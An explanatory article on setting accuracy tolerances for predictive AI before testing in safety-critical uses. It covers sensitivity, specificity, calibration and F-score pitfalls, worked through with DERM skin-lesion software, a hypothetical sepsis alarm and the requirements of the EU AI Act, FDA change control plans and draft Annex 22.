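# Setting accuracy tolerances in advance for AI predictions in safety-critical use

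## What an accuracy tolerance is and why it is fixed in advance

An accuracy tolerance is the largest error, or the lowest performance, that an organisation will accept from a predictive system in a stated use. Engineers have long set tolerances for manufactured parts. The drawing for a steel shaft gives a diameter and how far the finished part may differ from it, and an inspector rejects any shaft outside that range. A predictive AI system needs a tolerance wherever its mistakes can injure people, for example when it warns a hospital ward of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or a town of a flood. The organisation sets the tolerance before anyone sees how the system performs.

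A single accuracy figure is a poor substitute for a tolerance. DERM, a British software product, examines photographs of skin lesions and can discharge a patient without a doctor's review. Its maker, Skin Analytics, announced its European approval in *DERM makes medical history as world’s first autonomous skin cancer detection system*, and put its accuracy "in ruling out cancer" at 99.8%, against 98.9% for dermatologists. The Associated Press repeated the figure in a headline, *AI skin cancer detection app claims 99.8% accuracy rate* (2025). Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, is very rare in the general population, so a system that never reported it could score about as well.

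*Skin Cancer Diagnostics with an All-Inclusive Smartphone Application* (2022) cites an American Cancer Society figure of 91,270 new melanoma cases in the United States in 2018, or about 28 per 100,000 in a population of roughly 327 million. If only that year's new cases are counted, software that labeled every resident melanoma-free would have been about 99.97% accurate and would have missed every case.

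According to DocWire News' *AI-Based Smartphone Apps to Assess Moles Are Missing Skin Cancer Diagnoses*, SkinScan, an app that could legally be sold across Europe, cleared every lesion in the only study of it. The study covered 15 lesions, so the app missed all five melanomas and was right about the other ten. Fifteen lesions are far too few to judge an app by. Still, clearing every lesion gave 67% accuracy in that study and would give more than 99.9% in the general population, where melanoma is much rarer.

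The phrase "ruling out" suggests that DERM's 99.8% was its negative predictive value, the share of cleared patients who really had no cancer, and probably not its overall accuracy. The difficulty remains, because the two measures are equal for a system that clears everybody, so interpreting the figure requires knowing how common the disease was among the patients tested. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, all affiliated with the maker, reports 1,889 melanomas among 90,236 lesions with a confirmed outcome. Never reporting melanoma would have been right for 97.9% of those lesions. DERM's negative predictive value for melanoma was 99.9%, a real improvement, though smaller than the figure alone suggests.

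NICE, which advises England's health service on new technologies, gives more useful numbers in its assessment *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), and they can't be worked out from "99.8%". In company data from clinics already using DERM, the software caught 95% of melanomas. Across the studies NICE considered, it correctly cleared between 45% and 73% of the lesions that were not cancer.

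### The basic measures

Suppose a hospital tests a sepsis alarm on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom develop sepsis. The alarm sounds for 40 of those 50 and for 95 patients who never develop sepsis.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Someone has to decide which patients belong in which column. The reference standard is the measurement or judgement that testers take as the truth when they score predictions, here a diagnosis that physicians make from the patient's chart. Four measures follow from the table:

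- Sensitivity is the share of real events that the system predicted: 40 of 50, or 80%. Weather services call it the probability of detection.
- Specificity is the share of non-events for which the system rightly raised no alarm: 855 of 950, or 90%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that the event followed: 40 of 135, or about 30%.
- The false alarm ratio is the share of alarms that the event did not follow: 95 of 135, or about 70%.

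The false alarm ratio is easily confused with the share of patients without sepsis who set off an alarm, which is 95 of 950, or 10%. Both measures count the same 95 patients, but the false alarm ratio divides them by the total number of alarms. A nurse who answers an alarm will therefore find no sepsis seven times in ten.

Overall accuracy is the share of all predictions that were right, here 895 of 1,000, or 89.5%. An alarm that never sounded would score 95%, so by this measure the hospital would do better with no alarm than with this one.

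Positive predictive value also depends heavily on how common the event is. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients developed sepsis, an alarm with the same sensitivity and specificity would find 8 of them and raise 99 false alarms, so its positive predictive value would drop to about 7%. Sensitivity and specificity do not automatically change with how common the event is. However, Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2019) warn in *Targeted test evaluation* that they can still differ between hospitals, because patients and working practices differ.

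When a system predicts a number instead of a yes or no, the usual measure of accuracy is the average error, or mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap between forecast and measured value, ignoring direction. Four river-level forecasts that miss by 10, 10, 10 and 90 centimetres have an average error of 30 centimetres, and so do four that each miss by 30. A town behind a flood wall might survive misses of 30 centimetres but not one of 90. The root mean square error gives large misses more weight by squaring the gaps before averaging them, then taking the square root. It is about 46 centimetres for the first set and 30 for the second.

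For systems that predict a probability, testers look at calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 20% risk, about one in five of them has the event. Good calibration is separate from the ability to rank patients correctly. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. When the paper compared pairs of women, one with a malignant tumour and one with a benign tumour, ADNEX gave the woman with the malignant tumour the higher probability in 91% of pairs. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change that figure, but even women at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery.

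Conversely, a model that assigned the overall rate of 5% to every patient in the sepsis example would match the observed frequency exactly but would not help doctors decide whom to watch. So a limit on calibration needs to be paired with a minimum standard for how well the model separates high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

### The six parts of a complete tolerance

A complete tolerance states the quantity predicted, the error measure, the limit, the population and conditions, the confidence required, and what happens on failure. For the sepsis alarm it might read as follows (the numbers are for illustration only, and a real hospital would have to argue for its own):

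1. Quantity predicted: whether a patient develops sepsis during a ward stay. Two physicians who cannot see the alarm log decide this from the chart, using the hospital's written definition. An alarm counts as a detection only if it sounds between one and twelve hours before onset.
2. Error measure: sensitivity and specificity, with each patient counted once.
3. Limit: at least 75% sensitivity and at least 85% specificity.
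4. Population and conditions: all adults on the general wards who do not have sepsis on arrival. The alarm runs on the live record system, with whatever test results are late or missing on an ordinary day. Patients for whom it produces no score count as "no alarm".
5. Confidence required: 95%, for each measure separately.
6. On failure: staff do not see the alarm's output, the existing screening by nurses continues, and the supplier may return with a new version for a test on new patients.

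The hospital can turn this tolerance into an acceptance criterion, which is a pass-or-fail rule for one particular test. The rule uses the confidence bound, the lowest true performance that is plausible given the test data at the stated confidence level. Detecting 40 of 50 events gives an observed sensitivity of 80%, but with so few events the bound is about 68%, so the alarm fails. Its specificity passes comfortably, with a bound of about 88%. If the tolerance had left out its fifth part, the confidence level, the hospital would have accepted the alarm on the same data.

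Vagueness about the first part can be just as harmful. In one of the DERM studies, a single dermatologist diagnosed every lesion that was not biopsied, and NICE's committee worried that this could bias the result. Cases without a usable prediction can also distort results. Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues (2025), in *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, ask researchers to define the population, the target condition, the test and the accuracy measure before a study begins, and to decide how they will treat events that interfere with the test. In their example, a patient stops a lung scan because of shortness of breath. Researchers might count the scan as positive, since breathlessness hints at disease, or as an error. If they drop such patients, as is common, the test can look more accurate than it is. Many cases can lack a usable prediction. In the company's data, about a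 quarter of lesions on the urgent skin-cancer pathway were unsuitable for DERM.

The fourth part matters because a model that performs well in one setting often performs worse in another. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triaging of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* (2024) reports the expected calibration error of one model, which is roughly the average gap between its predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies. This error was 0.010 on cases like those the model had learned from and 0.160 on cases from a different distribution. The model would therefore meet a limit of, for example, 0.05 only on the first group of cases.

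A change of camera can affect whether an algorithm meets its accuracy limits. NICE's *Clinical and technical evidence* describes a skin-lesion algorithm that its testers set to 95% sensitivity. Its specificity across all lesions was 78.1% with images from an iPhone 6s and 45.5% with images from digital single-lens reflex cameras. The clinics that NICE assessed photographed lesions through a magnifying lens attachment. In June 2026, Skin Analytics (2026) launched DERM Zero, which it presents as working from a standard smartphone. Results obtained with the lens attachment would not by themselves show that DERM Zero meets the same limits.

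The last part of a tolerance is the consequence of missing it, because a limit with no consequence is only a target. NICE allowed the health service to use DERM for three years on condition that the company gathers further evidence. If the company does not, NICE may revise or withdraw its guidance. NICE reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged.

### Why the limit comes before the results

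Someone who has seen a model's results can usually choose a measure that makes those results look good. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from earlier research on how far social-media posts spread. A model that predicts whether a post will receive at least 10 re-posts is close to 100% accurate, because few posts do. With the same dataset and model specification, a model that predicts the number of re-posts explains about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tries both could publish the first result as a success and leave out the second.

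Choosing the measure after seeing the results also makes it more likely that an inadequate system will pass by chance. Suppose a team scores such a system on 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false pass. The probability that the system fails all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the probability that it passes at least one is about 64%, and the team will more often than not have a pass to report. Measures taken on the same patients overlap, so the true figure would normally be lower. But a team can easily have 20 options, since two definitions of sepsis, two time windows and five accuracy measures are enough.

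Naming the measures in advance and requiring all of them to pass limits the chance of accepting an inadequate system. *A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort* describes the standard rule for diagnostic studies, in which sensitivity and specificity must each meet a predefined minimum for the test to succeed. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false pass, a system that falls short on either measure passes at most 5% of the time.

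The limit should also be fixed in advance because it is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, and people tend to adjust that judgement towards whatever the system achieved. A supplier whose product reaches 82% will find good arguments for a limit of 80%. Korevaar and colleagues describe a study of rules for diagnosing bacterial throat infections in children, whose investigators had committed to requiring more than 85% for both sensitivity and specificity. One rule's observed figures met both limits, but its confidence region extended outside the limits, and the investigators concluded that none of the rules was accurate enough. The experts they cited had asked for a sensitivity of at least 80 to 90%, so a limit of 80% would have been easy to defend after the results were known.

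Few studies seem to set a minimum accuracy in advance. Korevaar and colleagues cite a review of 126 published diagnostic accuracy studies, of which only 12% reported any statistical test of a hypothesis related to their aims and no more than 11% justified their sample size. They argue that without a stated minimum, authors can easily present a test as useful when its results do not support that. Health bodies can also set the minimum. *Diagnostic accuracy of active pulmonary tuberculosis screening during detention admission* cites a 2014 World Health Organization meeting that called for tuberculosis screening tests to have at least 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity.

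Hofman and colleagues split the commitment in two, which partly answers the objection that a team should not fix anything at the start, when it knows least about the problem. Researchers record the problem, the data and the measures before they train a model, and make a second record before they run the final test. They may check the data beforehand for gaps and errors, but not for how the inputs relate to the outcome. The written records let readers see any later change of plan, though they don't prevent one.

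### Tolerance and operating threshold

Many systems produce a score, and the operating threshold is the score above which the system raises an alarm or acts. An engineer can quickly change this setting. Suppose the hospital lowers the threshold of its sepsis alarm. The alarm now detects 45 of the 50 cases and sounds for 190 patients without sepsis, so sensitivity rises to 90% and specificity falls to 80%. The tolerance has not changed, so the alarm now fails the specificity limit it met before.

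The iPhone algorithm shows the same trade-off in real data. At the 95% sensitivity setting its specificity was 78.1%, and at a setting that caught every melanoma it was 64.8%. Korevaar and colleagues say a requirement on sensitivity alone is usually pointless for tests that produce a score, because testers can always lower the threshold until the test meets it. Van Calster and colleagues go further and see no sound basis for a demand such as "at least 90% sensitivity", because the threshold that achieves it depends on specificity and on how common the disease is. They want doctors to choose the threshold by weighing the harm of a missed case against the harm of a false alarm. However the hospital chooses the threshold, it must not change once the final test begins, because the testers would then be fitting the threshold to the same patients they are using to check it.

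Outcome feedback, which researchers also call performativity, occurs when a prediction, or the action it triggers, changes the outcome or data being predicted. If a sepsis alarm prompts a doctor to give antibiotics early enough to prevent sepsis, the hospital's records will show a false alarm.

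## Who fixes the tolerance and what the rules require

The hospital in the sepsis example set its own tolerance, but a real hospital seldom does so without outside information. The company selling the alarm supplies performance figures, which a regulator or test laboratory may already have checked. All three parties can influence the tolerance, and each lacks information that the others have.

### What each party knows

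The developer knows which patients the model learned from, how sensitivity and specificity change as the operating threshold moves, and where earlier versions failed. It does not know how many nurses work the night shift in a particular hospital or how long they take to reach a patient. It also profits from a lenient limit, and if it decides alone, it can set the limit just under what its product achieved, using whichever measure makes the product look best.

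An independent evaluator, such as a regulator or a test laboratory, has no product to sell, although the developer often pays its fees. It can hide the test data from the developer and collect data from several hospitals, which helps a great deal when the event is rare. With only 50 sepsis cases, the alarm failed its 75% sensitivity limit. Suppose an evaluator pooled cases from eight such hospitals and the alarm caught 320 of 400. The observed sensitivity would still be 80%, but the lower confidence bound would rise from about 68% to about 76%, and the alarm would pass.

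However, an evaluator that decides alone has to set one limit for all buyers, even though their false alarm rates can differ. Where 5% of patients develop sepsis, the sepsis alarm raises about 2.4 false alarms for each case it finds. Where only 1% do, it raises about 12. Nurses might cope with the first rate but start ignoring the alarm at the second.

The user knows what happens after an alarm, how well the current screening works and how much staff time a false alarm takes. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe a hospital where dermatologists examine high-risk patients every year, while everyone else sees a general practitioner first. In their view, software would have to outperform the dermatologists to replace them, but a lower standard might be enough if it only supplemented visits to the general practitioner.

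A user that sets the tolerance alone usually has too few cases to test the product properly. It may also have already signed the contract, which gives it a strong reason to find the results acceptable. If every hospital set its own tolerance with no outside check, patients' protection would depend on which hospital treated them.

### A workable division

These strengths suggest a division in which the developer declares performance, the evaluator checks the declaration, and the user sets the limit for the local use. For the sepsis alarm it could work like this:

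1. The hospital writes down its limit and its reasons, based on the harm of a missed case, the time its nurses have and the performance of its present screening.
2. The developer declares the sensitivity and specificity of a fixed version of the alarm, at a stated operating threshold and for a stated group of patients.
3. The evaluator tests that version on patients whose records the developer has never seen, and reports the confidence bounds.
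4. The hospital compares those bounds with its limit. It then runs the alarm on its own wards with the output hidden from staff, to check that local performance is not much worse.

The first step will rarely be free of the developer's influence, because the hospital has probably read the developer's figures in the sales brochure. Written reasons help, since a limit based on staffing and the current screening is harder to adjust to match those figures. In the second step, the developer should declare figures for several operating thresholds, and the evaluator should test each one. If the developer declares figures for only one, a hospital that wants fewer false alarms can't tell whether another threshold would suit it.

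Small users such as rural clinics will struggle to set a tolerance themselves because they lack statisticians and have too few patients. A national body may have to set it for them, much as NICE assessed DERM for the whole English health service.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides the work differently. Its accuracy rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many AI products whose failure could injure people. The Act's definitions, reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), distinguish the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. The provider defines the system's intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use.

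Article 9(8) is the provision of the EU AI Act that comes closest to requiring a tolerance. Providers must test a high-risk system before they sell it, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The provider therefore has to choose both before the test. The Act does not define "probabilistic threshold". It could mean a limit with a required confidence, such as "at least 75% sensitivity, with 95% confidence", or an operating threshold, such as "raise the alarm when the predicted risk exceeds 20%". The first reading is more sensible, because a tester can test a system only against a limit of that kind. But a provider could comply with the second reading and never state how much error is acceptable.

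The Act's definition of testing data supports the first reading. Testing data are used for an independent evaluation "to confirm the expected performance" of the system, and the provider must state what it expects before anyone can confirm it. "Independent" does not mean that an outsider must run the test. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain, most providers may assess their own compliance, and only certain systems must go to a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to inspect products. The Act also does not require a provider to deposit its thresholds with anyone before testing.

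Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" throughout a system's life but sets no number and no preferred measure. In its request for technical standards, the European Commission explained that "accuracy" here means the capability to perform the intended task, not the statistical measure of the same name. *Recital 74* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), an explanatory passage, ties the appropriate level to the intended purpose and to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The state of the art is an awkward guide for a tolerance because it describes what products can achieve, which may be well short of what patients need. For example, the best sepsis alarm on the market could still miss too many cases.

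The Act is more exact about paperwork. Providers must declare the accuracy level and the measures in the instructions for use. Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, adds:

- the measures used and why they suit the system;
- the overall expected accuracy for the intended purpose;
- the accuracy for the particular groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used;
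- test logs and test reports, which the responsible people must date and sign.

The dates let an inspector check whether the thresholds were set before the results. The figures for separate groups matter because an average can hide poor performance in one group. For the same reason, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that providers report different measures separately, though the Act does not explicitly require this. If a provider merges sensitivity and positive predictive value into one score, an outsider can hardly tell how the provider weighed missed cases against false alarms.

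Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. But the Act does not require deployers to set an accuracy limit of their own. Suppose the instructions for a hospital's alarm declare 80% sensitivity and the hospital measures 79%. Monitoring would raise no concern because the alarm is performing nearly as declared, yet 80% may never have been enough for that hospital's wards. To check whether the alarm is accurate enough for them, the hospital has to write its own limit before it starts monitoring.

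### The new dates and the missing standard

None of these duties applies yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed the high-risk rules through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under the final text from the Council of the EU (2026), the rules apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which range from education and law enforcement to the safety of electricity supply. For AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. DERM and the sepsis alarm would normally fall under the later date.

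Systems already on sale can stay outside the rules for longer. If a provider lawfully sells even one unit of a model before the relevant date, it may go on selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private clinic could therefore buy an alarm in 2029 that nobody had tested under Article 9(8), though medical device law would still apply to it.

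Late technical standards were one of the reasons for the delay. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the matching part of the Act. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expected the accuracy standard to be prEN 18229-2, then titled "Accuracy and robustness". However, a July 2026 overview from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), now lists that number as "Transparency". DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a project entry from Germany's standards body, still has the old title above a summary that deals only with transparency.

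Accuracy has moved to a new Part 4, prEN 18229-4, and robustness to a Part 5. DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the Part 4 project, about sixteen months before the first high-risk rules apply. The German draft of Part 2 is dated January 2027, about sixteen months after DIN's project for it began in September 2025. At that pace, Part 4 would have only just reached the draft stage when providers first needed it, although the drafters may be able to reuse earlier work.

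Related standards are further along than the one on accuracy. CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies, released a draft of *AI Risk Management* (2026) for comment in May 2026. It covers the subject of Article 9, so it may give providers some help with testing before the accuracy standard is published. Portail Qualité also lists a published standard on quality management and one in development on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision.

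### Should the rules contain numbers?

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think it is right that the Act sets no numerical threshold. They argue that a provider makes four linked choices: which measures to use, how to balance them, which data to measure them on, and what result is good enough. Each choice involves a judgement about harm. A threshold of 90% means something different if the provider changes the measure or tests on easier patients, so they argue that a uniform threshold across all high-risk uses "cannot work".

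They do not expect the standards to fill the gap either. European standards bodies usually avoid hard questions of value, and experts in many fields disagree on acceptable error rates. They predict that the standards will mostly govern procedure, telling providers how to select, measure and document accuracy but leaving the acceptable level to them. The stated scope of Part 4 fits that prediction. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, it will contain requirements and guidance on accuracy that are "not specific to any particular sector", and a document that covers both exam marking and skin cancer detection can hardly set a useful sensitivity limit.

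A rule that covers only procedure doesn't stop a provider from setting too loose a tolerance. The provider could choose a minimum sensitivity of 60%, justify it in detail, test against it properly and sign all the documentation. An inspector who thought 60% was too low would have no agreed figure to cite.

The argument against a uniform number shows that one limit can't serve every use, but it doesn't rule out a regulator setting a limit for one narrow use. The World Health Organization meeting mentioned earlier agreed on minimums for tuberculosis screening. American rules for some medical devices contain numerical minimums, and international aviation rules list desired accuracies for weather forecasts.

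The EU has also long set numerical limits in product law. Recital 74 refers to the EU directive on measuring instruments, under which a new cold-water meter may be wrong by at most 2% at ordinary flow rates and 5% at very low ones. Limits are easier to set for water meters than for sepsis predictions, because everyone agrees on what a litre is and an error has much the same consequences across the EU, while even the reference standard for sepsis is open to dispute.

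The Omnibus tied some of the rules more closely to individual sectors. The high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission must instead write equivalent safety requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission must also request standards that combine the AI Act with existing product laws. Neither change sets a numerical tolerance, but people who know one type of machine and how it injures its operators are better placed to agree on one than a committee writing for every sector.

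It would probably be sensible for a sector regulator or health body to set a minimum for each well-defined use and leave users free to demand more. Inspectors could then enforce the minimum, and a busy emergency department and a quiet rural ward would not have to accept the same alarm. The minimum would also have to allow for uses in which a weaker system does no harm. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that software which only decides who sees a specialist first might be acceptable even if it performs worse than the existing procedure. A minimum therefore has to specify the job the software does as well as the disease.

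### Medical devices that change after approval

Fixing a tolerance in advance is harder when the product will change. A developer may want to retrain a sepsis alarm every year on data from new patients, and each version could perform differently. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would normally have to review a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A 2022 amendment to device law lets a manufacturer obtain approval for certain changes beforehand through a predetermined change control plan.

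In December 2024, the FDA finalised *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, its guidance on what such a plan should contain. The plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, and a general promise to improve the model is not enough. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and in combination.

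The modification protocol is where the tolerance belongs. It covers four matters:

- how the manufacturer will collect data and keep the test data separate from the training data;
- how it will retrain the model, and which parts of the model may change;
- how it will evaluate the result, including the measures, the statistical analysis and the acceptance criteria;
- how it will release the update, inform users and monitor performance afterwards.

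For the sepsis alarm, the protocol might require each retrained version to show at least 75% sensitivity and 85% specificity, with 95% confidence, on 400 new sepsis cases and a stated number of other patients. If a version fails, the manufacturer does not release it under the plan. If it passes, the manufacturer can release it without a new FDA submission, provided the manufacturer has followed the plan and the change is within the plan's scope.

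This is an unusually strict form of advance commitment, because the manufacturer and the regulator agree on the criterion before the model it applies to exists. The manufacturer proposes the number and the FDA decides whether to accept it, so the division of roles is closer to the workable one described above than the AI Act's usual self-assessment is. The hospital still has no formal part in the decision and has to compare the update with its own limit.

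The AI Act may allow something similar. It defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A provider that planned its yearly retraining in detail could argue that the new version is not a substantial modification.

International work on medical AI has so far dealt mainly with good practice rather than limits. In January 2025, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published ten principles in *Good machine learning practice for medical device development*. They include separate training and test data and monitoring after release, but no numerical limits. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, has taken a more practical approach with the AI Airlock, launched in 2024, in which developers work through regulatory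 problems with the regulator and the health service. Few hospitals could build their own monitoring for falling performance in the AI products they already use, and one of the first products in the scheme was a service from the company Newton's Tree that provides it.

### Annex 22 and the manufacture of medicines

The clearest instructions on acceptance criteria come from Annex 22, a proposed addition to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice for medicines. Inspectors' organisations also circulated the draft internationally as PIC/S's *Annex 22*. It applies to AI models in critical uses that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, and has separate sections on acceptance criteria, the independence of test data and the confidence of predictions.

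The EU's draft Annex 22 is not yet in force. The EU consulted on it in 2025, and GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the European Medicines Agency scheduled a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 to gather expert advice on developing it further. The agency is reassessing whether to keep the draft's exclusion of generative AI from critical uses. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a software vendor's guide updated in October 2026, still treats the annex as a consultation draft.

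Under the draft, a manufacturer must define and approve its measures and acceptance criteria before acceptance testing begins. An expert in the manufacturing process is responsible for the criteria, so the decision rests with the user, whereas the AI Act leaves it to the provider. QbD Group's *Inside the EudraLex Annex 22* explains that the model must also perform at least as well as the process it replaces. If human inspectors catch 92% of cracked vials, a camera system that catches 90% does not meet this requirement, even if it costs less.

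That rule gives every factory a minimum without setting one figure for the whole industry, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues raise a difficulty with any comparison with people. A camera might catch 95% of the cracked vials but reject twice as many sound ones as the inspectors do, and "at least as well" does not make clear whether it has passed. The manufacturer also has to know how well its present process works, so a factory that has never measured how many cracked vials its inspectors miss will have to do that first.

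## Choosing the error measure and setting the limit

Before setting the numerical limit that the vial camera must meet to pass, someone has to decide which errors the limit applies to and how many errors of one kind are worth accepting to avoid one of the other.

### Which errors to limit

In safety-critical work a miss is usually worse than a false positive, but not always. *Cost-effectiveness of cerebrospinal biomarkers for the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease* values avoiding a false positive at $11,345, because it spares someone unnecessary treatment, and avoiding a miss at $9,954, because an earlier diagnosis brings earlier access to treatments that improve quality of life. A team that assumed misses were worse would have put its strictest limit on the wrong error. It helps to write down what happens to a person after each kind of error before choosing a measure.

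Ranking systems by overall accuracy amounts to assuming that a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, as Flores, Schiff and colleagues explain in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025). They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three, with a share above 50%. A buyer will therefore often have to ask the developer for separate counts of misses and false alarms.

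For systems that forecast a quantity, a limit can apply to the average error or to large errors. Suppose a town evacuates whenever the forecast river level comes within 50 centimetres of the top of its flood wall. Only a forecast that is more than 50 centimetres too low can let water over the wall without warning. A useful limit would allow at most 1 forecast in 200 to be too low by more than that amount. The town could not verify a limit that allowed no such errors, because no test can show that they will never happen. A longer test also tends to find a larger worst error, so a supplier could improve its chances of meeting such a limit by testing less.

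A system can also meet an overall limit while working badly for one group. Suppose 10 of the 50 sepsis patients in the hospital's test take drugs that suppress the immune system and can mask a fever. The alarm finds 5 of these 10 and 35 of the other 40. Its overall sensitivity is still 80%, but it is 50% for patients on these drugs and about 88% for the rest. Setting a separate limit for each group would expose this, though ten cases are too few to measure sensitivity precisely. The hospital could collect more cases from such patients, or exclude them from the alarm's permitted use and have nurses continue screening them.

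Groups also overlap. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that a test set can contain the right share of women and of each ethnic group, yet still misrepresent the women within one ethnic group. An organisation that wants a limit for such a subgroup has to say so before anyone collects the data.

Sometimes the main constraint is capacity. If a hospital's emergency team can visit only 20 patients a day, a false alarm may use up a visit that another patient needed. Flores and colleagues treat such decisions separately from those that staff can make for each patient independently. When the number of visits is fixed, the natural measure is how many of the 20 highest-scoring patients have the condition.

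### Why a combined score makes a poor limit

Developers often merge two measures into one number, most commonly the F-score, which combines positive predictive value (machine-learning researchers call it precision) with sensitivity (they call it recall). The usual version, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, and it can also be worked out from counts:

F1 = 2 × cases found / (2 × cases found + false alarms + missed cases)

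For the sepsis alarm this is 80 / (80 + 95 + 10), or 0.43. Suppose a second supplier offers an alarm that goes off much less often but misses far more patients.

| | Cases found (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original alarm | 40 | 95 | 80% | 90% | 0.43 |
| Quieter alarm | 24 | 37 | 48% | 96% | 0.43 |

The two alarms have the same F1 score, so under any F1 limit they either both pass or both fail. With separate limits of 75% sensitivity and 85% specificity, the quieter alarm fails, and the results show that it fails because it misses half the patients.

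The two alarms have the same F1 score even though the quieter one finds 16 fewer cases and raises 58 fewer false alarms. At this level of F1, one found case therefore counts as much as about 3.6 false alarms. Nobody at the hospital chose that ratio, and it changes with the score. At an F1 of 0.8, one found case counts as much as only 1.5 false alarms.

Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, applied F1 to four hypothetical tests for a cancer that 20% of patients have. They assumed that doctors would biopsy patients above a risk threshold between 5% and 10%. A 10% threshold means accepting nine needless biopsies for each cancer found. F1 was highest for the test with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and lowest for the test with 99% sensitivity and 47% specificity. Yet among 10,000 patients, the more sensitive test would find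 780 more cancers and lead to 3,440 more needless biopsies, which is between four and five per extra cancer and well below the nine that doctors would accept.

The F-score has a setting, called beta, that can give sensitivity more weight. Assel and Vickers found that beta had to exceed 2.4 for the F-score to rank a test with 95% sensitivity above one with 90%, as the doctors' preferences required. A beta of 3 gave the right order when 20% of patients had the cancer, but it gave the wrong test the higher score when 12.5% had it and doctors would biopsy at a 10% risk. An organisation that fixes its tolerance in advance rarely knows the prevalence precisely enough to choose a reliable beta.

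Separate limits, however, can reject a worthwhile trade. When the hospital lowered the alarm's operating threshold, it found 5 more cases but raised 95 more false alarms, or 19 for each extra case. A hospital that thinks a missed case is worse than 19 false alarms should prefer the lower setting, yet that setting fails the 85% specificity limit. Van Calster and colleagues object to fixed minimums for sensitivity partly for this reason, and this part of their objection is fair. The hospital can address it by writing down how many extra false alarms it will accept for each extra case found, along with a minimum for each measure that must be met whatever the trade. The Alzheimer's analysis similarly mapped every pair of sensitivity and specificity at which a hypothetical test would be worth its cost.

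### Where the number can come from

Specialists in laboratory medicine have argued for decades about how much error to allow in a blood test. At a conference in Milan in November 2014, the field's European federation revised its earlier ranking of ways to set such limits. *Defining analytical performance specifications* (Sandberg, Fraser and colleagues, 2015) presents the resulting consensus, which describes three approaches. A laboratory can base the limit on how measurement error affects patients' health, on how much the measured substance naturally varies, or on the best performance that current methods achieve. The consensus favours the first two, but accepts that different tests suit different approaches and allows combinations. Anyone who proposes a limit should also state its rationale, its source and the quality of the evidence.

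Natural variation mainly helps to show when a tighter limit would be pointless. Jones, Bell and colleagues give the example of triglycerides, a type of blood fat, in *Applying the Milan models to setting analytical performance specifications*. A person's own level varies by about 20%, while the laboratory methods across one country varied by less than 3.5%. The laboratory error adds less than 2% to the total variation a doctor sees, so a better method would hardly help.

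The reliability of the reference standard also limits how accurate a predictive system can be shown to be. If two physicians reading the same charts disagree about one sepsis case in ten, a requirement of 99% sensitivity would largely test whether the alarm agreed with the physician who scored the cases.

An organisation can base a predictive system's error limit on the consequences of errors, the method the system replaces, the best performance now achievable, or a budget of tolerable harm. The consequences of errors and the best achievable performance correspond to two of the Milan approaches.

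### The consequences of errors

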